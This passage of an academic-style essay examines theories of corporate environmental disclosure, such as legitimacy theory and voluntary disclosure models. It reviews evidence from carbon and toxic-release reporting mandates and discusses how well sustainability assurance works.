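But the spill made the risks of offshore drilling more material, so companies could have added those warnings under their existing duty to report material risks, without a new law or a request from investors. The evidence from disaster plans is also ambiguous. A company earned a point for mentioning laws that require such a plan, so regulatory attention to drilling safety could have raised the scores of companies that had nothing new to report about their own preparations.

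A legal duty to disclose may not produce the information the law requires. *Environmental Disclosures in the Oil and Gas Industry*, a study of oil companies' reports in the 1990s, found that disclosure rose as regulators applied more pressure. Most firms said they had set money aside for clean-ups, but at most about half of these firms published the amount, which they had to do if it was material. When firms respond to a rule with vague statements, it is difficult to tell whether they are complying or managing their image.

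When a firm is under threat, publishing figures probably protects its share price better than general statements do. *Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* examines cotton textile firms whose shares fell when they faced a new environmental standard. Shares fell less for firms that had published figures on what the standard might cost them than for firms that had given other kinds of information. A threatened firm that is writing for investors should therefore publish cost estimates, because a page about its values would do little for its share price.

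A researcher could apply this test to the Valdez spill, because the oil companies' annual reports from before and after March 1989 still exist. Patten's seven items mix different kinds of disclosure, so the researcher would score the reports again item by item, alongside those of companies in an industry that the spill did not threaten. The scores would show whether the oil companies had added estimates of their liabilities or more paragraphs about stewardship.

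## Can legitimacy theory be proved wrong?

Scoring the oil companies' reports again would be a good test of legitimacy theory only if some result could count against it. Critics doubt that any could. Suppose newspapers report that Denby's waste has reached a river. If Denby's next environmental chapter is longer, a legitimacy theorist can say that the company is repairing its legitimacy, and if it is shorter, that the company is avoiding attention. Nobody is criticising Marlow, so its yearly chapter must be there to maintain legitimacy. Theorists have an explanation for every combination:

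| | Firm discloses more | Firm discloses the same | Firm discloses less |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threat | It is repairing its legitimacy | It has not noticed the threat, or is answering critics elsewhere | It is avoiding attention |
| No new threat | It is gaining legitimacy for something it plans to do | It is maintaining its legitimacy | It feels secure enough to say less |

Researchers have used several of these explanations. South African companies cut back their environmental disclosure after an earlier increase, and de Villiers and van Staden (2006), in *Can less environmental disclosure have a legitimising effect?*, argued that disclosing less can also help a company's legitimacy. Pirzada explained British firms' lower disclosure partly by different national expectations, and still counted the result as support for legitimacy theory. Different national expectations would have explained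 higher disclosure equally well.

This flexibility can make the theory impossible to test. Suppose 40% of firms would write more about the environment this year whether or not they were threatened, because reports are getting longer anyway. A sceptic would then expect 40% of threatened firms to write more. If a legitimacy theorist predicts 80%, each threatened firm that writes more doubles the odds favouring the theorist over the sceptic (80/40), and each one that doesn't cuts those odds to a third of what they were (20/60). But if the theorist adds that threatened firms often go quiet, and so also expects 40%, no number of reports can show which of them is right.

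### The same company, studied twice

Researchers have tested legitimacy theory and rejected it. In *Corporate Social Reporting: A Rebuttal of Legitimacy Theory* (1989), Guthrie and Parker examined 100 years of annual reports by BHP, the Australian mining and steel company, to see whether peaks in social disclosure matched important events in the company's history. Social disclosure covers subjects such as staff and community work as well as the environment. The amount of disclosure varied a good deal, but they could not confirm legitimacy theory as the main explanation.

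The environment was a partial exception. Jupe quotes their conclusion that the theory was "marginally supported for environmental issues". Their result is therefore stronger evidence against legitimacy theory as an explanation of social reporting in general than of environmental disclosure.

In *An examination of the corporate social and environmental disclosures of BHP*, Deegan, Rankin and Tobin (2002) returned to the company for the years 1983 to 1997. They used press coverage of an issue to measure public concern, then compared it with what BHP wrote about that issue. Coverage and disclosure rose and fell together on several issues, including the environment, and they concluded that BHP had disclosed partly to legitimise itself.

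Both teams studied BHP, so differences between companies cannot explain the disagreement. But the periods they studied overlap by only three years, so both results may be right. For much of the century that Guthrie and Parker studied, few Australians probably expected a steelworks to account for its smoke. A legitimacy theorist can fairly say that BHP had no reason to discuss smoke in 1910, but must then accept that a long passage about smoke in that year's report would have counted against the theory.

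The measure of threat also changed, from a list of major events to newspaper coverage. The list shows what later seemed important about a company, while newspaper coverage is closer to what the public was reading at the time. It also gives a separate figure for each issue in each year, so researchers can detect smaller changes in public concern.

The later study also has weaknesses. With 15 annual reports, a correlation has to exceed about 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, and a researcher who tests many issues will find some significant correlations by chance. Coverage and disclosure may also have risen together over the period for unrelated reasons, or the same event may have caused both. If a BHP mine polluted a river, newspapers would write about it and BHP would have a clean-up to report, even if its managers never read the coverage. Still, the researchers chose a measure of threat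 that did not depend on BHP's disclosures, so the test could have failed, and the positive result is some evidence for the theory.

### Companies that do not fit

Patten had suggested that researchers look at how industries other than oil respond to threats, and Campbell and colleagues did so with five British companies. They blamed the theory's mixed results on misjudged threats and on the growing number of places where companies can publish, and they questioned the usefulness of future studies that use only annual reports.

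A researcher can check whether a company published environmental information elsewhere by reading its brochures and website. Checking whether managers misjudged a threat is harder, because the researcher needs interviews or internal papers to learn what they believed at the time. If the only evidence that managers failed to notice a threat is that they disclosed little, the explanation is circular.

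Five companies are also too few to support a strong conclusion. If each had a 50% chance of appearing to fit the theory by luck, the results would be mixed about 94% of the time.

A tobacco company should be an ideal case, since its legitimacy has been under threat for decades. In *Communication at the Edge*, Tilling (2004) studied Rothmans' annual reports from 1955 to 1999 and on a first reading found examples of the expected attempts at legitimation. But Tilling and Tilt (2010), cited in *Gaining, maintaining and repairing organisational legitimacy*, found that managers may not see external disclosure as an important tool once a company is losing its legitimacy.

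A tobacco company that is losing its legitimacy might plausibly disclose less, since a page on tree planting will not help if most people have made up their minds about cigarettes. Tilling and Tilt distinguish six phases, in which a company establishes, maintains, extends, defends, loses and finally gives up its legitimacy. The extra phases make the theory more realistic, but also easier to fit to any set of reports. A researcher who reads the reports first can assign a company that discloses a lot to the "defence" phase and one that discloses little to the "loss" phase. To avoid this, the researcher would have to date the phases from other evidence, such as opinion polls or new restrictions on smoking.

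Even a comparison group does not guarantee a clear answer. Jupe reports Walden and Schwartz's (1997) finding that companies outside the oil industry also disclosed more about the environment after incidents like the Alaskan oil spill. This could be evidence that the threat to oil companies mattered less than a general trend. Walden and Schwartz concluded that companies were responding to public policy pressure, which can affect many industries at once. They may have been right, but a theorist who accepts that explanation should be able to name companies that were not under pressure and predict that they did not disclose more.

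### Predictions that are too easy

Jupe set out five predictions in advance, which is better practice than explaining the results afterwards. But some were unlikely to fail. One was that companies would give more space to favourable than to unfavourable news. Almost any theory in which managers choose what to print predicts the same.

Another prediction was that companies that disclosed prosecutions or enforcement notices in their environmental reports would publish longer reports. Jupe identified these companies from the reports themselves, so a company that didn't disclose a prosecution would count as having none. If Denby hid its two fines and published a short report, it would appear to support the prediction. Using court records would have made the test stricter.

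Jupe also predicted that companies with separate environmental reports would write more about the environment in their annual reports. That pattern may show only that some companies write a lot. The predictions that companies in environmentally sensitive industries would be more likely to publish separate reports have a similar weakness, since legitimacy is only one of several reasons they might report more.

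*The role of environmental disclosures as tools of legitimacy* makes the more specific prediction that firms with poorer environmental records will publish more positive material to offset them. Evidence that equally visible clean firms publish just as much would count against the theory.

### Replies from legitimacy theorists

Deegan is one of the best-known critics of legitimacy theory and one of its leading users. In *Introduction*, Deegan (2002) described the theory as "relatively under-developed" but useful. That paper opened a special issue of *Accounting, Auditing & Accountability Journal* that became the most cited in the journal's history. In *Legitimacy theory*, Deegan (2019) again called for the theory to be refined and suggested how, while acknowledging that the paper rested largely on one researcher's opinions.

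Spence, Husillos and Correa-Ruiz argue in *Cargo cult science and the death of politics* that researchers on social and environmental reporting developed their theories apart from the study of organisations and the social sciences generally. This isolation may be part of the problem. For example, Suchman's three forms of legitimacy are more specific than the approval of "society" and would let a researcher say whose approval a company needs.

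*Gaining, maintaining and repairing organisational legitimacy* is an attempt at this kind of refinement. The researchers followed four environmental issues at a company in New Zealand. When an issue affected a few important stakeholders, the company acted quickly and directly, without using external reporting to manage its legitimacy. When the public, regulators and media could all see the issue, it acted and reported. It also used reports, rather superficially, to win support for a decision about its long-term future in the country.

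This pattern makes legitimacy theory's predictions about silence more definite. If only twelve residents know that Denby's lorries have damaged their road, we would expect Denby to repair the road and leave the damage out of its annual report. If the damage makes the national news, we would expect the report to mention it. A legitimacy theorist can no longer explain silence about a national scandal by saying that the company was dealing with it directly. But the researchers derived the pattern from the same four cases that it explains, so it still needs to be tested on other companies.

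Other theorists question whether legitimacy theory has to compete with its rivals. Gray, Kouhy and Lavers (1995), in *Corporate social and environmental reporting*, argue that legitimacy theory, stakeholder theory (which concerns a company's relations with particular groups) and political economy theory (which concerns conflicts of power in society) can enrich one another by explaining disclosure at different levels. This seems a reasonable way to interpret 13 years of British reports, but it makes the theory's claim weaker. If legitimacy theory is a way of looking at reports, researchers can find it useful, but they should not say that a set of reports supports it unless different reports would have counted against it.

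Patten (2019), in *Seeking legitimacy*, observes that the theory has survived almost constant criticism from scholars. Its survival is weak evidence for it, since a theory that fits every outcome would survive too. Patten is more worried that recent articles on corporate responsibility in *The Accounting Review*, a leading American journal, ignore the theory. Cho (2021), in *CSR Accounting New Wave Researchers*, cites Patten's count that none of 11 such articles from 2011 to 2016 mentioned it. Cho complains that these researchers assume companies disclose only to inform investors. If Cho is right, they are unlikely to design a test that could count against their own theory.

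### The same question for economists

Economists who study voluntary disclosure can also explain every outcome. Outsiders usually cannot observe what disclosure costs a firm, so an economist who infers the cost from the number of silent firms will always find one that fits. In Verrecchia's model, with firms' values spread evenly from 0 to 100, a firm stays silent if its value is below twice the cost of disclosure. If 30 firms in 100 say nothing, the cost must be 15, and if 70 say nothing, it must be 35.

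The basic voluntary disclosure model does predict that the least valuable firms stay silent. Suppose Marlow is worth 80 and says nothing, while Denby is worth 40 and publishes a full report. This contradicts the model if disclosure costs both firms the same. An economist can still make the model fit by assuming that disclosure costs Marlow more, perhaps because its figures would help rivals copy its sealed process. If investors pay 15 for a silent firm, Marlow stays silent at any cost above 65, and Denby publishes at any cost below 25.

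Dye's explanation is similarly flexible, because outsiders rarely know how likely a manager is to have the information. Economists can sometimes find independent evidence, for instance by asking whether a rival could learn anything useful from a firm's figures. They should do this before checking whether the firm published the figures.

So the difference between the theories is smaller than critics of legitimacy theory sometimes imply. Voluntary disclosure theorists do have an advantage, because their equations force them to say what must change for a firm to behave differently. Suppose a trade association gives its members free reporting software, and the cost of disclosure falls from 20 to 10. The threshold drops from 40 to 20, so the new disclosers should all be firms worth between 20 and 40. Even without knowing the exact costs, an economist can predict that the new disclosers will be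 worth less than the firms that were already publishing.

### Results that would count against each theory

A single company is unlikely to refute either theory, since its managers may be careless or unusually frank. Researchers need many firms, and should decide how they will measure threat or cost before they read any reports. They could then test predictions like these:

| Theory | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
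|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | When press criticism on one issue increases, exposed firms write more about that issue than similar firms do | Both groups change by the same amount |
| Legitimacy | Among equally visible firms, poorer performers publish more positive material to offset their record | Clean firms publish as much or more |
| Legitimacy | Extra reassurance fades when public attention does | It continues at the same level for years |
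| Legitimacy | Firms deal directly with problems that only a few stakeholders know about, and report widely known ones | Firms report both kinds equally |
| Voluntary disclosure | When disclosure becomes cheaper, more firms publish, and the newcomers perform worse than earlier disclosers | The newcomers are as good or better |
| Voluntary disclosure | Silent firms perform worse than similar firms that publish hard figures | Silent firms are equally clean |
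| Voluntary disclosure | Clean firms have less reason to publish where outsiders already know their performance | The link between performance and disclosure is just as strong there |

Total made fewer environmental statements the year after the Erika sank. This fits the prediction about fading attention, but it covers only one company and one year. The evidence Smith cites on how often managers volunteer forecasts of bad news contradicts the simplest voluntary disclosure models. Economists can explain those forecasts by assuming that managers have other motives, but unless they can say in advance which managers have them, they are protecting their theory in the same way as a legitimacy theorist who explains silence after the fact.

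## When reporting becomes compulsory

Voluntary disclosure theorists predict that silent firms perform worse than similar firms that publish hard figures. This is hard to check from company reports, because silent firms give researchers nothing to compare. Compulsory reporting provides the missing figures. Suppose Marlow has published its greenhouse gas emissions for years and Tilbury, the middling solvent maker, never has. Once a law requires both to report, anyone can compare Tilbury's emissions with Marlow's.

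Such a law creates a natural experiment, in which an outside event divides firms into groups much as an experimenter would. It also removes a signal, because investors can no longer learn anything from the fact that Marlow reports. They have only the figures and whatever the company chooses to write alongside them.

*Environmental Disclosure Within Legal and Accounting Contexts* (Jorgensen and Soderstrom, 2007) lists three reasons a firm may disclose nothing: it has no environmental liabilities, its manager does not know about them, or the manager is hiding bad news. The paper uses the 1997 model by Li and colleagues, in which informed managers disclose small liabilities and withhold large ones, so a mandate should reveal the large ones. But if Tilbury had never measured its emissions, it was not hiding them, and the law produces new information.

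### What each theory predicts

| | Voluntary disclosure theory | Legitimacy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental performance of firms that were silent | Worse than that of firms already reporting | Better, since firms under little pressure had little reason to report |
| Share prices of firms that were silent | Down, on average, by the cost of reporting | Down if the new figures attract critics |
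| Soft text around the required figures | No particular reason to add it | More of it, especially around bad figures |

The share price prediction follows from the earlier example, in which disclosure costs 10. Silent firms are worth between 0 and 20, and investors pay 10 for each. When a law makes them all publish, each must pay that cost, so the average silent firm's price falls from 10 to 0. The figures cause no further loss on average, because investors had already assumed that silent firms were poor. Firms that were already reporting are unaffected. If silent firms lose much more than the cost of reporting, investors had overvalued them.

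### Britain's carbon rule

Emissions may be falling anyway when a law takes effect, so researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, which relies on the same kind of subtraction as the example of Denby's and the paper mill's reports. Suppose firms subject to a new law emit 200 tonnes each before it and 170 afterwards, while similar firms abroad go from 200 to 186. Subtracting the second group's fall of 14 tonnes from the first group's 30 gives an estimated effect of 16 tonnes, or 8% of the original 200.

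The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. Researchers can check whether the groups changed by similar amounts in earlier years, but they cannot rule out that something else, such as a new tax on coal, affected only one group at the same time as the law.

In 2013 Britain began to require listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. They must include emissions from the electricity and heat they buy, and also give emissions relative to a measure of activity, such as sales. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared industrial sites owned by these companies with sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe. They took emissions from the register of the EU's carbon trading scheme, to which the sites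 already reported, so they had data from before the law even for companies that had not published their emissions.

Emissions at sites owned by British companies fell by about 8% relative to the other sites. Emissions also fell by about 10% relative to sales and 13% relative to the cost of goods sold, so the companies did not simply produce less. Their gross margins did not change significantly.

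The effect is surprising because the law revealed little new information. Anyone could already look up each site's emissions, and more than two thirds of the British companies had been sending figures to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a voluntary scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that a single company total in the annual report works as a "pillory". They also think the law may have caused a partial disclosure equilibrium to unravel, ending the kind of silence Tilbury had kept.

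The same regulations also required companies to report on human rights and on environmental matters generally, which may have contributed to the 8% reduction. The register covers only sites in Europe, so it could not show whether companies had moved polluting production elsewhere. *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (Jouvenot and Krueger, 2019) estimated a reduction of 16%, but it relied on figures that companies had volunteered and on estimates by private data firms, whereas the 8% comes from verified data.

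#### Who had been silent?

*Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms* (2024) examines companies' silence more directly. It compares large companies listed in London that had published their emissions in annual reports before the law required it with those that hadn't. The voluntary reporters emitted on average about 3.6 million tonnes a year more than the silent companies. At first sight this is what legitimacy theorists predict, and the study describes voluntary reporting as a search for legitimacy.

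However, the comparison uses total tonnes of emissions, and companies that report voluntarily are usually larger. The British result shows that an investor who took silence as a sign of high total emissions would have been wrong on average, but it doesn't show that the silent companies ran cleaner plants.

The study also reports that the law raised the market value of voluntary reporters, measured by Tobin's Q, and lowered that of silent companies. The estimated gain of 0.546 for voluntary reporters is relative to silent companies and applies to a company that emits only 1,000 tonnes a year. The gain shrinks as emissions rise. By my calculation from the published coefficients, it disappears at roughly 300,000 tonnes, and at a million tonnes voluntary reporters do worse than silent companies by about 0.11. So the law seems to have favoured voluntary reporters with low emissions, as an economist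 would expect if comparable figures let investors tell clean firms from dirty ones.

Every study of this kind also faces the problem that a mandate changes conduct as well as reporting. Tilbury may cut its emissions before its first compulsory report, which would then understate what the company had been hiding. Researchers therefore need emissions figures that predate the law and come from a source other than the compulsory reports, but few countries have anything like the European register.

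### Measured, then published

The American greenhouse gas programme lets researchers study the measurement of emissions separately from their publication, although the two usually start together. From 2010, more than 6,200 industrial sites, which produced about half of the country's emissions, had to measure their greenhouse gases and report them to the EPA. The first reports were due in September 2011, and the EPA published the figures in January 2012, so the sites had been measuring their emissions for two years before the public saw any results.

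Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these sites with Canadian ones, which had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. Once the American sites' emissions were made public, they fell by 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian sites. Tomar also estimated what the American sites had emitted before 2010, and found no significant fall when they began to report privately. Measurement alone therefore seems to have done little. But two years may be too short to replace a boiler, so part of the later fall could be a delayed response to measurement.

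Tomar argues that managers used the figures to compare their plants with those of their rivals. Sites with higher emissions relative to output than their peers went on to cut more. Data that was public at the time predicted those cuts, but more recent figures that rivals could not yet see did not. The spread of emissions within industries narrowed by 20 to 31%. Companies that often looked up their rivals' financial filings also cut more.

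The motive seems to have been political. The cuts were larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation, and Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. This fits the political cost hypothesis better than legitimacy theory. Greenhouse gases may be a hard test for legitimacy theory, though, because people living near a cement works can't smell the carbon dioxide it emits.

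In Verrecchia's model, a firm has a reason to stay silent because what competitors learn from its disclosure is a cost to it. Under compulsory reporting, the same learning reduces pollution. A firm that would never volunteer details of its furnaces may still gain from a law that makes every firm publish them.

### The first toxic release figures

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is the best-known mandate. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health and the environment. But it is also one of the hardest mandates to evaluate, because nobody recorded toxic releases before 1987 and so there is no baseline.

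Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that when the EPA first published the data, in June 1989, companies in the register lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value that day. The loss was far more than the cost of filling in the forms. It suggests that the data came as bad news and that investors had not assumed the worst about silent firms, although the unravelling argument requires them to. Hamilton also found that journalists were more likely to write about firms with higher figures.

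Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, found a flaw in studies of this type, which arises because every company's figures came out on the same day. If crude oil prices also fell that day, all oil shares would drop together, and a researcher who counted each drop as separate evidence would be too confident. When Bui allowed for this, the losses of petroleum companies were no longer statistically significant. Chemical firms, which reported the largest releases, may still have suffered losses.

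Bui also examined why refineries reported lower releases. They had become cleaner, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals. But their toxic air releases rose and fell with ordinary pollutants that the government already limited, such as sulphur dioxide. Equipment installed to meet a sulphur limit may also capture some toxic chemicals. Refineries also had lower toxic releases relative to output in states that set their own reduction goals. Bui concluded that disclosure may have helped, most probably because state and local governments used the data to write stricter rules.

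Bui describes the first year's data as unreliable and notes that the EPA checked only about 50 plants in its quality surveys.

The EPA later added hundreds of chemicals to the list. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011), in *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, followed thousands of sites after one such expansion. Sites close to their company's headquarters and sites owned by private firms improved faster. The researchers suggest that senior managers feel the disapproval of the town they live in, which is close to legitimacy theory, although headquarters can also send engineers to a nearby plant more easily. The result for private firms fits poorly with the view that mandates work mainly through investors, because these firms have no share price to protect.

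### Who pays for the improvement?

In 2008 China required companies in two stock exchange indices to publish reports on their social responsibility, but did not require them to spend anything. In *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) compared these companies with others that did not have to report, and found that profitability fell afterwards at the companies that did. Pollution also fell in the cities the rule affected most. A summary from their university, HKUST, *CSR When Companies Pay and Society Benefits* (2019), gives reductions in those cities of 28% for industrial wastewater and 24% for sulphur dioxide between 2006 and 2011. Those seem to be total falls over the period, so the rule may account for only part of them.

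Chen and colleagues reason that companies would have cleaned up earlier if it had been profitable, so the reports must have exposed them to outside pressure. State-owned companies accounted for most of the lost profit, while private ones accounted for most of the fall in pollution. The researchers attribute this difference to conflicts of interest at state-owned companies, whose managers may pursue political goals with the shareholders' money.

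A different kind of Chinese mandate had a worse result. Jiang, Kang and colleagues, in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure*, studied a rule that made some companies report what they did to reduce poverty, in addition to their general social reporting. These companies spent more on fighting poverty and polluted more, especially if they were short of money. If a law makes Denby publish its charitable spending but not its releases, Denby may fund the charity with money it would have spent on filters.

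### What firms write around the required items

A reporting mandate sets some of the content and leaves the rest to the company, so the optional material can show whether firms still manage their image. France is the most useful case because its law came early. From 2001 it required listed companies to report on their social and environmental record, and many did not comply at first.

*The Normativity and Legitimacy of CSR Disclosure* (Chauvey, Giordano-Spring and colleagues, 2015) compared the reports of 81 listed French companies for 2004 and 2010. The companies gave CSR significantly more space in 2010, and there was some evidence that the quality of disclosure had improved, though it remained low. Fewer companies included negative information about their performance. The factors that legitimacy theorists use to explain disclosure were associated with the differences between companies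 in both years. The law had apparently not ended strategic reporting.

Chelli, Durocher and Richard (2014), in *France's new economic regulations*, reached a more favourable view. They found lasting improvement between 2001 and 2011 in the environmental reporting of 26 companies from the CAC 40, the index of France's largest listed firms, even though the law carried no penalties. They explain this with a different branch of legitimacy theory, in which companies come to accept a rule as normal and stop treating it as a threat to manage. Both findings may be right, since the largest companies are the most visible and the best staffed. But neither study has a comparison group, and European companies were writing longer reports anyway, so we can't tell how much of the growth came from the law.

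*Environmental expenditure disclosure strategies in a regulated context* examines how French listed companies responded to a requirement to disclose their environmental spending. Some ignored it, some gave a "facade" response, and some gave a substantive one. A company's industry, the environmental criticism it faced and the presence of socially responsible investors all helped explain its response. So even a required figure can become soft disclosure if nobody enforces the rule.

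### Compulsory on paper

Companies listed in the United States must disclose certain environmental sanctions, such as fines. Luft Mobus (2005), in *Mandatory environmental disclosures in a legitimacy theory context*, found that the more oil refiners disclosed about such sanctions, the fewer violations they later committed. She uses legitimacy theory to interpret this as refiners repairing their legitimacy, after having to admit breaking the law, by obeying it, which is the first of Lindblom's four strategies.

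The interpretation assumes that the law decided who disclosed. According to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2009), a magazine report on research by Andrea Romi, many American companies did not disclose the sanctions they were supposed to, and the SEC had not made enforcement a priority. Companies that obeyed the rule suffered on the stock market, while those that did not disclose did better. If disclosure was in practice a choice, the refiners that disclosed may have been the more conscientious ones, which would probably have broken fewer rules later anyway. A stricter test would use court or agency records to identify sanctioned refiners, then compare those that disclosed their sanctions with those that hid similar ones.

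Romi's finding also undermines the idea that a mandate ends signalling. Where a rule is weakly enforced, honest compliance is still costly, and some firms avoid it. Investors who punished the firms that disclosed were punishing them for being candid, unless they thought that the silent firms had nothing to disclose.

Some companies can also avoid a reporting rule legally. Jorgensen and Soderstrom cite evidence that firms managed their operations to stay below the thresholds for reporting to the TRI. Reported releases then fall by more than actual ones. A solvent maker that cut its use of each of six chemicals from just above the threshold to just below it would drop off the register, although pollution nearby would hardly change.

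### When governments withdraw the rules

Several governments have recently begun to loosen compulsory reporting. The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022 was meant to apply to about 50,000 companies. In February 2025 the European Commission proposed to exempt about 80% of them. That December, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million.

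In the United States, the SEC adopted climate disclosure rules in March 2024, suspended them within weeks because of lawsuits, and voted a year later to stop defending them in court. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end greenhouse gas reporting for most types of site in the programme that Tomar studied. California, by contrast, passed a law in 2023 that requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business there to report their emissions, starting in 2026. A federal appeals court blocked a companion law on climate-related financial risk in November 2025 while a legal challenge continued.

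Relaxing a reporting requirement could also test the two theories. If a company no longer has to report, its decision to continue becomes a signal again. Voluntary disclosure theorists would expect cleaner companies to continue and dirtier ones to stop. Legitimacy theorists would expect companies under public scrutiny to continue, whatever their record, and those that attract little attention to stop.

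Researchers can't run this test on the SEC's rules, which never took effect. Europe looks more promising. Some listed companies with 500 to 1,000 employees reported for 2024 before the EU raised the threshold, and researchers could compare them with slightly larger companies that must keep reporting.

The reverse test also has problems. Companies that have paid for a reporting system can continue cheaply, so fewer may stop reporting than either theory suggests, and investors will remember the old figures for a few years. Ending the American programme would create a more basic problem, because researchers need its public emissions data to tell whether the sites that stop reporting are the dirty ones. In Europe, they could still look up industrial sites in the carbon trading register.

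## Assurance and investors

Even if a law makes Tilbury publish its emissions, readers may not trust the figure. This problem doesn't arise in the economists' models, where managers never lie. In practice, a company can hire an assurer, an outside party that checks the report and publishes a conclusion. If readers trust assured figures more than unsupported claims, Marlow can use assurance to show that it is clean. If they find both equally convincing, Denby can rely on unsupported claims.

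### What the assurer checks

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes international standards for this work and explains them in *Frequently Asked Questions International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000* (2025). The assurer gathers evidence on whether the report is free from material misstatement, which means errors or omissions serious enough to matter to readers. The amount of evidence needed depends on the level of assurance.

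Reasonable assurance is the level of assurance that a financial audit gives. The assurer gives a positive opinion, for example that Denby prepared its figures in accordance with the GRI standards in all material respects. Limited assurance involves less work, and the assurer says only whether anything came to its attention that suggested the figures were wrong. To give limited assurance on Denby's 900 tonnes, the assurer might ask the plant managers how they reached the total and compare it with last year's. For reasonable assurance, it might also go through the meter records and recalculate the figure. Unsatisfied assurers can qualify their conclusion, give an adverse one or decline to give any, according to *Sustainability Assurance* (2024), a guide from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC).

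The assurer's conclusion covers the report, not the plant's environmental performance. If Denby correctly reports that it released 900 tonnes, the assurer should confirm the figure, so a heavy polluter can publish a fully assured report. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, which should stop Denby from leaving out its toxic releases, but only if it asks for assurance on the whole report.

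IFAC (2026) found that three quarters of large global companies had assurance on at least some of their sustainability information, up from 51% in 2019. However, IFAC (2023) explains that its surveys count a company even if the assurer checked only one greenhouse gas figure, and between 80% and 83% of assurance from 2019 to 2021 was limited. Among companies outside the G20 that had assurance, IFAC (2024) found that 97% had it for greenhouse gas emissions but only 51% had it for all four categories of information it tracks. Denby could therefore count as an assured company even if the assurer had briefly checked its carbon dioxide figure and nothing on its solvents.

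Audit firms did 59% of sustainability assurance work in 2024, up from 55% the year before, according to FM magazine's *Global sustainability reporting standardisation improving, report finds*. Consultants and other providers did the rest. Assurers from any profession can use the IAASB's new standard, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, if they follow a code of ethics that covers independence and belong to a firm with a system of quality control.

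When assurance is voluntary, the company chooses the assurer and pays the fee, so the assurer has some reason to please its client. *Does assurance on CSR reporting enhance environmental reputation?* (Birkey, Michelon and colleagues, 2016) describes interviews by Jones and Solomon at 20 British firms, where most of the managers were reluctant to support outside assurance. Their reasons included cost and doubts about the assurers' independence. Accountants and consultants also seem to assure reports differently. O'Dwyer and Owen found that accountants were more cautious, while consultants paid more attention to whether a report was complete and balanced. The consultants had often been involved while the company was preparing the report, so they knew it better but were less independent of it.

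### Who buys it

Voluntary disclosure theorists see assurance as a signal. Bagnoli and Watts (2017), in *Voluntary Assurance of Voluntary CSR Disclosure*, modelled firms whose good works are hidden from outsiders. If assurance is not too expensive, the more responsible firm buys it, so readers can infer from the reports how each firm behaves. All firms then have a reason to behave better.

Assurance is a reliable signal only if assurers catch enough false claims. Suppose Marlow, which is clean, is worth 80 and Denby, which is not, is worth 40. Investors pay 80 for a firm if an assurer has approved its claim to be clean and 40 if not. Assurance costs 5, so Marlow buys it and is left with 75. Denby could buy it too and falsely claim to be clean. It would also be left with 75 if the assurer missed the lie, but with only 25 if the assurer caught it and the exposure cost Denby another 10. Denby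 therefore does better by lying unless the assurer catches at least 70% of false claims. Reasonable assurance might meet that standard, but limited assurance, which most companies buy, might not. Once investors realised this, they would pay less for firms with an assurer's approval, and Marlow would have less reason to buy assurance.

Legitimacy theorists would say that Denby can look responsible without lying. It can ask an assurer to check a few accurate figures and print the assurer's conclusion at the back of its report. They think inviting inspection makes a company look responsible, so they expect assurance to be most common among firms under public scrutiny.

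Simnett, Vanstraelen and Chua (2009), in *Assurance on sustainability reports*, studied 2,113 companies in 31 countries that published reports between 2002 and 2004. Companies that wanted to make their reports more credible and build their reputations were more likely to buy assurance. This finding fits both theories, since a company may want credibility to prove its record, as Marlow does, or to calm its critics, as Denby does.

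*Causes and consequences of voluntary assurance of CSR reports* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2019) came closer to a test, using 17,050 yearly observations of firms in 40 countries from 2009 to 2015. Firms more committed to corporate social responsibility (CSR) were more likely to publish a separate report, have it assured, hire one of the world's four largest accounting firms to do so, and have more of the report checked. Clarkson, Li and colleagues interpreted this as signalling. But their data on companies' social and environmental records came from a commercial database, and scores in such databases sometimes reflect policies and reporting as well as low pollution.

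The American evidence is less favourable to signalling. According to Birkey and colleagues, Casey and Grenier (2015) examined 2,649 reports from 1993 to 2010 and found that firms with more recorded CSR concerns were more likely to buy assurance. They suspected that some of these firms were managing their image. Firms with more strengths tended to hire accountants, and those with more concerns consultants. If accountants are harder to satisfy, both theories could be right, with clean firms buying the stricter check and exposed firms the easier one. But firms may also choose consultants because consultants know more about pollution.

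Assured firms also tend to disclose more. Cho, Michelon and colleagues (2014), in *CSR report assurance in the USA*, found that large American firms were more likely to have assurance if their reports were more extensive, and that industry also mattered. Dutta and Dutta (2020), in *Impact of external assurance on corporate climate change disclosures*, found that among 37 listed Finnish companies, assured firms disclosed more about climate change, whatever type of assurer they used. They also cite a study of 2014 data by Giannarakis and colleagues, which found more climate disclosure both among assured firms and among firms with worse environmental performance. A long, assured report could therefore easily come from a firm with a poor environmental record.

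### Finding mistakes

If assurers check reports thoroughly, they should find errors, and companies do make them. According to *Restatement of CSR Reports*, 39% of the reports that the world's 250 largest companies published from 2006 to 2013 restated at least one figure, and restatements became more common over the period.

Michelon, Patten and Romi (2015) found more restatements among companies that had assurance, whether from accountants or consultants. If Denby restates last year's releases from 700 tonnes to 900, its reports may be unreliable, but the restatement could equally mean that the assurer found a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. Some restatements also have innocent causes, such as a new method of calculation.

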